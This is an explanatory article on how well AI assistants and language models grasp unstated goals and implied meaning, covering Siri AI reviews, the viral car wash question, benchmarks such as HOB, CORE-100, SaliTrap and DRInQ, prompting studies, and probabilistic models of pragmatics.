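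Siri AI reached the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, still labelled a beta and with a waiting list. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*, but Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. An iPhone 14 with the latest software therefore still has the older Siri. iPhones in the European Union also still have the older Siri, and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Siri AI is not available in China while Apple works through regulatory requirements. Anyone with a supported phone can also turn it off.

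### What reviewers found

Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* compared the old and new versions of Siri over two weeks during the summer's test releases. The reviewer, who sets several alarms a few minutes apart, asked Siri to turn on the one for 7:30 and then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri named those for 7:33 and 7:36. The reviewer then told it to turn those on as well, and it did, which required connecting "those" with its previous answer. The research system behind the original Siri could also carry information from one message to the next, but only by filling slots in a command that a developer had laid out.

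Vague requests often worked too. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster who writes as podfeet (2026) describes asking Siri, "did I ever donate money to support Blip", while recording a video about the app. She only vaguely remembered donating, but Siri found a July 2025 email thanking her for the donation and a completed reminder to make one. Fifteen years earlier, Siri could not connect "When do I volunteer at school?" with a calendar entry that contained almost the same words. However, she also found that the new Siri had become "very hit or miss" when she used it on long walks.

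Other searches of personal history went less well. A reviewer for Cult of Mac asked about a dessert he had made for a party "a while back". Siri correctly identified a strawberry jello pretzel salad, but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. In TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, the reviewer asked for the date of his tickets for *Hubris* in October, and Siri found nothing. When he added that they were "at the Griffin", it found the email. Siri could evidently access the email, so the first search probably failed because Siri did not match the request to it.

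The same reviewer then asked, "What do I need to bring?" Siri told him to have the tickets on his phone or printed out, and he complained that it had considered nothing else. The question was about an evening out, but Siri treated it as one about tickets. A friend might also have suggested an umbrella, though the complaint seems a little harsh, since a theatre requires little else of its audience.

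Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* tested the latest version of Siri with requests from a demonstration of the original. Given "Take me drunk I'm home", Siri produced driving directions to the writer's house. It had recovered the intent from a scrambled sentence, although "take me" and "home" might have been enough for that. But driving directions serve the purpose poorly if the speaker is drunk and has no one else to drive, and a taxi would have been safer.

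Some failures may have been ordinary software bugs. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, wrote in November that Siri was better than in the past but still had inconsistent bugs in how and when it worked. *Siri AI broken*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a failure similar to the one with the month question. A tester asked a test version when the next Friday the 13th would be and kept getting the error message "Uh oh, something went wrong". A faulty connection to Apple's servers could have caused this as easily as a failure of understanding.

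Reviews were mostly favourable overall. David Pogue, a technology writer, tried 125 requests on the released version and called it "a life changer". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it was quite good, though not perfect. But reviewers disagreed on specifics. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* said the test version "stumbles a lot with follow up questions", whereas Techlicious had been impressed by how Siri handled them. Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026) found that Siri still set alarms instantly, without contacting a server. SlashGear's *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)* reported that dozens of commands all failed on a phone in airplane mode. It also found simple requests much slower than before, with "lights off" taking up to 20 seconds on an Apple Watch. The airplane-mode test is better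 evidence of whether Siri needs a connection than an impression of speed, at least for that phone and software version.

The reviewers' disagreements are unsurprising, since each chose their own requests and used a different device while Apple kept changing the software. The reviews show that the new Siri can handle requests that the old one couldn't, and that it still fails at some easy ones, but not how often. Measuring that would require testing both versions on a fixed list of ordinary requests, chosen before anyone had seen the answers.

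The causes are no easier to establish. MacStories plausibly credits the language models with Siri's better grasp of nuanced requests, but Apple also gave Siri a wider search of personal data and more ways to act within apps. To answer the question about the Blip donation, Siri had to have access to the email as well as interpret the question. A reviewer who sees only the reply cannot tell how much each contributed, whereas researchers who test a language model directly can keep the information the same and change only the request.

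### Siri and Alexa+ in the home

Amazon has also rebuilt its assistant around language models, under the name Alexa+. In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+* compared it with Siri on a new home device, the Apple HomeView. The tester easily ordered a pizza through the delivery service Uber Eats on an Amazon Echo Show 8, while Siri on the HomeView offered to make a phone call. That offer suggests that Siri understood what he wanted. Siri seems to have lacked a connection to a service that could take the order, so the comparison is better evidence of what the two assistants can do than of how well they understand.

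Siri's failure with a film request on the new Apple TV is harder to excuse, because the tester stated the important condition outright and Siri needed no other service to meet it. He asked for scary movies for kids, and Siri found nothing. When he asked for scary movies that were good for kids, its suggestions included *Alien* and *Seven*, a film about a serial killer. Streaming devices from Google and Amazon suggested films such as *Coraline* and *Hocus Pocus*. Yet the same article describes Siri combining several conditions in another request, when it found restaurants near Bryant Park in New York with at least four stars and lunch for under $50, then drafted a message with each one's address and top dish.

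## Questions that turn on an unstated goal

In the early 2010s, the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque looked for questions that, unlike the reviewers' requests to Siri, would test understanding rather than access to data. He wanted questions that people could answer easily without expertise and that a program couldn't answer by looking them up. One result was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences. In one pair, the councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. "They" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second, so a program that always picks the councilmen gets one of them wrong. Levesque also asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Probably nobody had written about this before, but anyone can answer by picturing a crocodile's legs next to a hedge.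 He acknowledged that a program could get it right by answering no whenever it finds no record of the animal doing so. The same method gives the wrong answer for a gazelle.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The post soon reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments.

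The user states the purpose in his first sentence, so a model doesn't have to guess that he wants a clean car. He leaves out the prerequisite that the car has to be at the car wash. He also mentions that the distance is short, which for most errands is a good reason to walk.

Jo connects the question with the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were working on programs that reason with logical statements, which need information about what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot carries a cup to the kitchen, the cup moves, but the fridge stays where it is and the cup keeps its colour. A programmer who had to write down every such fact would never finish. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader problem of how a system can identify which of the countless facts it has are relevant to a decision. The car wash question fits both versions,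 because walking leaves the car where it is, and a good answer depends on recognising that this matters. Language models don't work from lists of logical statements, so the original problem doesn't arise for them in the same form, but the broader one does.

Four chatbots are a small sample, but Wunderlich reported a larger test within days of the post, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 never did, and the answers of the remaining 15 varied between runs. GPT-5, for example, chose to drive in seven of the ten runs.

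Wunderlich's employer, Opper, sells access to language models and tools for giving them better context, and the post recommends such context as a remedy. Opper therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the failures, although it also published the full data. The forced choice also ruled out qualified answers. A chatbot in normal use could have recommended walking and added that the user should drive if the car needs to go through the wash, which would be clumsy but less misleading than a bare "walk".

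Some people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had a company called Rapidata put it to 10,000 people with the same two options. 71.5 percent chose to drive, a much lower figure than Wunderlich had expected. He writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5 percent in his own results, so the correct number is 46. The poll is a useful check on the claim that anyone would know the answer. But the participants only had to choose between two buttons and had nothing at stake, so it probably measures attention as much as understanding, and it doesn't show what people would do if they really had a car to wash.

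### Why "drive" is not enough

A correct answer to the car wash question is weak evidence that a model took the car into account. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive", but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but answered "walk" every time.

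Sonar's explanation showed that its reasoning was faulty. Another model could tend to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car, and its explanation might still sound sensible. It could also have learned the answer to this particular question. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer worked because it was on Reddit and models had since learned it. If she is right, later scores on it are even weaker evidence that models can grasp an unstated goal.

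Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the errand, much like changing the time of the flight in the alarm example. A user who wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash can leave the car at home, so if a model recommends driving again, this shows that it simply favours driving.

Li and colleagues applied this idea by varying the distance in small steps, writing 500 questions about many kinds of errand, and building 100 matched pairs.

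### Varying the distance

Researchers can directly read the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words when the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the numbers inside it. Li and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the car wash question, added the word "Final:" as the start of an answer, and compared the probabilities of the two words that could follow:

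score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a positive score means walking is more probable. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, meaning walking was between about nine and nearly a million times as probable as driving.

The researchers then tested 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop. A sensible model should favour walking to a nearby coffee shop and driving to a distant one, but it should favour driving to the car wash at any distance. If the need to bring the car determined the model's choice, the car wash scores would stay below zero and barely change with distance.

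Instead, the scores for the car wash fell with distance much as those for coffee did, but from a lower starting point. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured walking to a coffee shop up to three kilometres away. For the car wash, it favoured walking at one kilometre and driving at two. The errand shifted the model's preference somewhat towards driving, but its answer still depended on distance, even though the car needs to be at the car wash however far away it is.

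Li and colleagues found this pattern in all seven models and reproduced it with a petrol station and a tyre shop. They say the prerequisite shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount but does not control it.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the exception among the seven models, and its results show why one question can mislead. It favoured driving to the car wash in every wording. But its preference for walking was slight even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to take the score below zero. The model did badly when it had to produce whole answers. It chose to drive in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, and it correctly answered 31.7 percent of Li and colleagues' wider set of questions about bringing an object along.

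The slope of the curves does not by itself prove misunderstanding, because a person who knows that the car has to come along might also be more emphatic about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. The better evidence is that the other six models changed their answer as the distance grew. The method also did not let the models write out their reasoning first, so it measured the answer they were inclined to give immediately. Many models do better when they can work through a question before answering.

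### Which prerequisites models miss

The 500 questions, which Li and colleagues call the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), cover errands where something other than distance may lead a model to a bad answer. An option might be quick or cheap, or its name might sound right for the job. In 142 of the questions, a hidden prerequisite rules that option out. The table shows how often, on average, 14 models answered these questions correctly.

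| What the tempting option gets wrong | Example | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5 |
| A step or time window is missed | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7 |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Getting a tyre repaired at a petrol station | 83.9 |
| The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
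| A condition for the action doesn't hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |

The models averaged 84.2 percent overall, so they handled most hidden prerequisites correctly. The category in the first row was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because the other questions contain more of a hint. The word "sofa" brings weight to mind, but nothing in "the car wash is 50 metres away" draws attention to where the car is now.

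The last row also shows a problem with the tyre shop scenario in the distance experiment. The user has a flat tyre and the shop is 80 metres away, and Li and colleagues count driving as the correct answer. But HOB gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a mistake. The car wash and petrol station scenarios don't have this problem, so the main result doesn't depend on the tyre shop.

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) found a similar weakness with 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds. One is about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another is about whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat is due for repair. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40.0 percent on questions like these. The best model overall was Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which means that it writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. It scored 80.3 percent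 on the whole test.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed the car wash question were typically small or had thinking switched off. Tang's test is too small to confirm this. On the questions about bringing an object along, thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. But there are only five such questions, and although the paper describes ten runs of each, its totals imply three. That would make 15 answers per model, so GPT-5.4 would have gained two correct answers and Claude lost one. The paper also calls the questions trivially easy for people without having tested any people, and the Rapidata result is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

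HOB includes versions of its questions in which the prerequisite no longer applies, such as the gift card errand. The models averaged 73.9 percent on these, about ten points lower than on the questions with a prerequisite. That suggests some of their correct answers came from a general preference for the more cautious option. But the two versions of a question differed by about ten words on average, and any of those words might have changed the answer. Li and colleagues therefore didn't consider this good enough evidence, so they built a stricter test.

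### One hundred matched pairs

In the stricter test, CORE-100, the two versions of a scenario have the same question and the same two options, and differ only in the fact that matters. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces something too heavy to carry with something a person can take home on foot. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

Before testing any model, Li and colleagues had people check the pairs. Five raters from a pool of 22 chose the better option in each version, and nobody saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. A pair passed only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and the change to the scenario reversed their choice. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The HOB scenario about washing a car before a road trip failed even after a rewrite. The final set tests the same type of problem as the famous car wash question,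 with scenarios such as getting new tyres fitted across the street.

*Selectivity* is how much more often a model picks the action a prerequisite demands when the prerequisite applies than when it does not:

selectivity = (rate when the prerequisite applies) − (rate when it doesn't)

In July 2026, GPT-5.4 chose the demanded action 92 percent of the time when the prerequisite applied and 31 percent of the time when it had been removed. An ordinary test would have measured only the first rate. Selectivity is the difference between the two, which was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 for GPT-5.4. The human raters scored 0.867.

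A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always recommends walking or flips a coin. Only a model that switches between driving and walking at the right times can score close to 1. The table gives results for all ten models, which each answered every question seven times. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Model (July 2026) | Rate when prerequisite applies | Rate when removed | Selectivity |
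|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
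| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Every model acted as if a prerequisite existed when it didn't more often than it missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one and would have come first in an ordinary test, but it came fourth here. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, but Li and colleagues used those raters' answers to choose the scenarios, so people not involved in the selection would probably have scored a little lower.

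Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but one may matter more to a user. Driving to collect a lamp wastes some petrol, while walking to collect a couch wastes the whole trip, so a model that errs on the side of driving could be the better choice for practical advice. Selectivity is more useful for testing whether the prerequisite affects the answer, and for that purpose recommending the car for a lamp is as informative as recommending a walk for a couch.

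The weakness found in HOB appeared again when an object had to be at the destination. The models chose the right action 73 percent of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92 percent or more for every other kind of prerequisite. GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. When asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

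Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models, the most capable ones available, have not solved the car wash problem. That is true of several models in the table, but the averages obscure large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16 scenarios of this type when the prerequisite applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time. These four models' remaining errors are mostly in the other half of each pair, where the prerequisite does not apply. Some of them may have seen the viral question in training, and learning that the answer is "drive" would help only when the prerequisite applies.

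Li and colleagues also added a clause to each scenario that stated the prerequisite without giving the answer, such as a remark that the couch was too heavy to carry. As a control, they instead added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's light grey cover. Llama 4 Scout was right 16 percentage points more often with the useful clause than with the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B 12 points more often. This suggests that the models could use the prerequisite once it was stated, and that they missed it at least partly because they didn't bring it up themselves.

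### Mentioning the problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models object to requests that nobody can fulfil as stated, unlike the car wash question, where one of the two options works. This test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items. In one, a user plans to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take, what they will cost and how to schedule the workers. In another, a user wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The items contain six numbers on average, which can lead a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go on to work out the plan.

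Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 percent of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent, and eight models passed fewer than 30 percent. The more numbers an item contained, the fewer models passed it.

Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, so these scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They tried draft items on four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and kept those that caused failures. If a model spotted the problem in a naturally worded item, another model rewrote the item to make the problem less obvious. The four models are also among the 12 in the results, so the selection may have lowered their scores more than those of the others.

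Models sometimes mention the problem and then do the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44.0 percent of items. It mentioned the problem and stopped in only 27.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the problem but calculated anyway in 13.5 percent of items, and mentioned it and stopped in 54.8 percent. So a model can produce the relevant fact and still give an answer that ignores it. Wunderlich saw the same thing on a smaller scale when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

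Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognising the problem. They calculated this figure from failed answers only, so it leaves out every case in which the model recognised the problem and stopped. It is also hard to reconcile with their other results. The rates for passing, failing outright and complying add up to 99.7 percent of GLM-5.1's answers, but the 86.2 percent figure would require another 7 percent in which the model recognised the problem late. The comparison between 44.0 and 27.1 percent is a safer guide.

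The grading is also strict. The user with the funnel wants the sand moved, and the request limits each load to eight kilograms. A helpful answer might say that sand will run out of an open funnel, suggest a bucket, and calculate that 300 kilograms will take 38 trips. That would serve the user's purpose better than refusing to calculate anything. But the grader, a language model, had instructions to fail answers that identify the problem early and then go on to lengthy calculation or planning, so it might well have failed this one.

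Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. They took the items that four models had recognised as flawed but complied with, removed the task, and asked only whether the impossible thing was possible. The models answered correctly in 90 to 97 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the details of the task suppress knowledge the models have.

That conclusion is reasonable for these items but unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The researchers didn't repeat the harder cases, where a model never mentioned it. Every question in this follow-up also described something impossible, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Still, a current model probably knows that supermarkets refuse amusement park tokens. Li and colleagues' experiment with the added clause also suggests that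 models often have the knowledge they need and don't apply it.

### Whether better prompts help

If models already know the relevant facts, telling them to think about those facts might be enough to get the right answer. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested this on the car wash question in February 2026. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo told it to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it recommended driving, the correct answer, in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 of those runs, and in terms of the person in the other three. When Jo told the model where the car was parked but didn't ask it to state the task, it answered correctly in only six of 20 runs.

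In a March 2026 follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo put the same four steps into the coaching program's full instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another, though it had been right in all 100 runs with the short instructions alone. Jo suspects that the longer instructions made the model answer before reasoning, since they included the direction to "lead with specifics". In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

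Both studies used a single question, and neither included a version in which walking was the right answer. Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without the four steps, so the instructions may have contributed little to its perfect score.

Larger studies disagree about how much prompting helps. Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether the tools and conditions in a request could achieve the task, and to stop if they couldn't. This raised GLM-5.1's pass rate on SaliTrap from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent. Two other instructions produced gains of 18 to 22 percentage points. The researchers see this as evidence that simple prompting can correct much of the problem.

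Li and colleagues found almost no benefit on their matched pairs from telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. They had planned these 12 comparisons, one for each instruction and model, in advance. After they corrected for multiple tests, the only statistically significant improvement was a rise of 0.041 in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it broke the goal into steps. Six of the 12 changes were for the worse.

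The most important difference between the two studies is that every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so it cannot show whether an instruction also makes a model object to possible requests. If an instruction made a model object to everything, the model would pass all 1,145 SaliTrap items, but its selectivity on matched pairs would be zero. Something close to this happened when Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. The model did no better when the prerequisite applied, but it acted on absent prerequisites 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

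There was also more room for improvement on SaliTrap. Li and colleagues' four models already chose the right action between 87 and 100 percent of the time when the prerequisite applied, so no instruction could have raised that by 30 points. GLM-5.1 started at about 26 percent on SaliTrap, partly because the researchers chose items that models had failed.

The instructions also differed. Wu and colleagues told models to stop if the request was impossible, which addresses the habit of mentioning a problem and carrying on. A model that has to choose between walking and driving can't do that, so telling it to stop wouldn't help. Even with this instruction, GLM-5.1 failed more than 40 percent of the items. It now failed to raise the problem in only 0.4 percent of its answers, so in most of the remaining failures it must have raised the problem too late or done the calculation anyway.

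Prompting can do more than make models more cautious. On HOB, where models wrote free answers, telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten runs from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. The model improved both when the prerequisite applied and when it didn't, so extra caution can't explain the gain. The same instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score but made it worse at questions with a real prerequisite. Li and colleagues say that HOB and CORE-100 differ in too many ways to tell why GPT-5.4's gain disappeared on the matched pairs.

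One reason to doubt the HOB figures is that the language model grading the answers had information about the hidden prerequisite. In a separate check on CORE-100, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers and gave it a note of the prerequisite. Where the prerequisite no longer applied, GPT-5.4 applied it anyway, a fault it shared with the models it was grading, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question and the correct answer.

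A fair test of Wu and colleagues' instructions would pair each impossible request with a similar one that is possible. The user could move the sand with a bucket instead of a funnel, or pay the supermarket in banknotes instead of tokens. If a model given such an instruction flagged the funnel as unworkable but calculated the trips for the bucket, that would show the improvement was real. The test would also need newer models, because the latest Claude and GPT models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026.

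## Tests of implied meaning, and the dispute over what passing them shows

The user in the car wash question made it clear that he wanted a clean car. But in many conversations the listener has to work out what the speaker wants, because the same words can express several intents. Probability theory gives an exact account of how a listener could do this. It also helps in judging tests, because it distinguishes between what the listener already knew about the situation and what the listener learns from the words.

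### "Can you open the window?"

Someone who says this may want the window opened, or may want to know whether the listener is able to open it. To choose between the two by Bayes' rule, the listener needs a *prior* for each, which is how probable that intent was before the speaker said anything. The listener also needs a *likelihood*, which is how probable these words are from a speaker with that intent. The rule multiplies the two for each reading and divides by the total:

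P(request | words) = P(request) × P(words | request) / [P(request) × P(words | request) + P(question) × P(words | question)]

Suppose the two people are in a stuffy living room, where the prior probability of a request is 0.9. People who want a window opened can ask in many ways, so assume a 0.3 chance that they choose these words. Someone asking about ability has fewer ways to put it, so assume a 0.6 chance. The probability that the speaker is making a request is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.06), or about 0.82, so the listener should open the window.

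If the speaker is instead a therapist testing a patient's arm, the prior for a request drops to 0.1. With the same likelihoods, the probability of a request falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.54), or about 0.05, so the patient should answer the question.

In both rooms, the words were twice as likely if the speaker was asking about ability as if they were making a request. A request is therefore the better guess only if its prior probability is above two thirds. It usually is, because the listener's ability is normally evident, as *Language as action*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching notes, points out.

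These numbers are invented, and better ones can't be derived from Bayes' rule alone. A listener who knew nothing about therapists would use the living-room prior in the clinic and go to the window.

### The rational speech act model

The likelihoods, at least, can be calculated rather than guessed. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the *rational speech act model*, which calculates them from the assumption that speakers choose words for their effect on a listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model's three layers. In the formulas, s is what the speaker has in mind, u is what the speaker says, and ∝ means "proportional to".

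Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × (1 if u is true of s, otherwise 0)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − cost of u])

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

The literal listener takes words at face value. The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right answer with little effort, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best ones. The pragmatic listener, who represents a real person, infers from the words what would have made the speaker choose them.

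For example, a table might hold a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". On hearing "blue", the literal listener considers the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But "circle" fits only the circle, so if α is 1 and all words take equal effort, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. No word fits only the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener compares a half with a third and concludes, with a probability of 0.6, that "blue" means the blue square.

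A strong prior can overturn this. If the listener already thought the circle was three times as likely as the blue square, perhaps because the speaker had been asking for it all morning, the listener would give a probability of two thirds that "blue" meant the circle. As Scontras and colleagues point out, a listener can draw the inference that favors the square and still think the speaker probably meant the circle.

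The basic model doesn't cover the question about the window, because it handles only words that are true or false of an object, and a question is neither true nor false. Still, the online textbook *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* opens with a similar indirect request, for salt. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, by Goodman and Frank, describes extensions in which the listener also infers the speaker's goals, which lets the model explain irony, hyperbole and metaphor. In the window example, the speaker's goal might be to get some air without seeming to give an order.

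Language models don't contain these three layers as separate steps, though training may have given them something that produces similar answers. One way to test this is to keep the words the same, change the situation, and see whether a model's interpretation changes when a person's would.

### Tests of implied answers

Earlier tests mostly changed the words. In 2022 Laura Ruis and colleagues gave models exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves", where people take the reply to mean no. Models trained only to predict text did worse than people, and the method of further training made a large difference. A year later, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared people with models on several kinds of indirect and non-literal language, and the largest models did well.

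Later summaries disagree about how far models have come. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human level on selected tests, while smaller ones often read literally. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), puts scores well below human performance overall, but its evidence is a benchmark from 2024. Scores also depend on the type of test. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), the model Mistral-large scored 84 percent when the wording of a Korean sentence matched what the speaker was doing with it, and 56 percent when it didn't.

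*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes the situation. A father who sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she plays a video game is telling her to stop. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is admitting that she hasn't done hers. Each test item describes a situation, gives the question, and offers five interpretations, most of which would be right in some other situation.

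GPT-4o wrote most of the material. Paid annotators then chose the best interpretation of each item. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five annotators agreed, and used the annotators' choice as the correct answer. They tested 12 models on 400 of the harder items, where random guessing would score 20 percent.

| | Correct on the hard items (percent) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 88 |
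| OpenAI o3 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 |

The 21-point gap between people and the best model overstates the difference in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed about them, and they had already discarded items on which the annotators disagreed with each other. On the whole set, GPT-4o scored 82 percent. (The paper's introduction also gives GPT-4o 76 percent on the hard items and describes it as the best model, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

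When the models answered wrongly, they read too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to lower the volume, but models interpreted it as an apology.

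Siri got simple questions wrong because it matched words, whereas these models read too much into a small detail. They gave the word "confidently" more weight than the prior expectation that siblings who offer to carry shopping usually mean it kindly. The error resembles the one in the matched pairs about errands, where models often acted on prerequisites that didn't apply.

Instructions helped the weakest models most. When Arai and Ren told GPT-5 Nano to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intent in turn, its score on the whole set rose from 41 to 73 percent, while larger models' scores barely changed. GPT-5 Nano evidently had much of the social knowledge it needed but wasn't using it.

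In these tests, the model chooses an interpretation from a list, which is easier than replying well. *Implicature in Interaction* studied models' replies. Its participants rated responses as more relevant and of higher quality when the model had been instructed to consider implied meaning, and in a follow-up they preferred those responses more often than the ordinary ones. So even models that can identify an implied meaning don't always make full use of it in their answers unless told to.

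### Tests of beliefs and intentions

What a person wants can depend on their beliefs, including false ones. A colleague who asks for "the file on my desk" still wants the file even if somebody has moved it. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe and intend *theory of mind*.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave theory-of-mind tests to GPT and Llama 2 models and to 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly at noticing *faux pas*, as when someone insults a gift without knowing that the listener gave it. But follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 had usually made the right inference and tended not to commit to it. Llama 2 scored higher than people on the same task, apparently because it tended to say that the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story.

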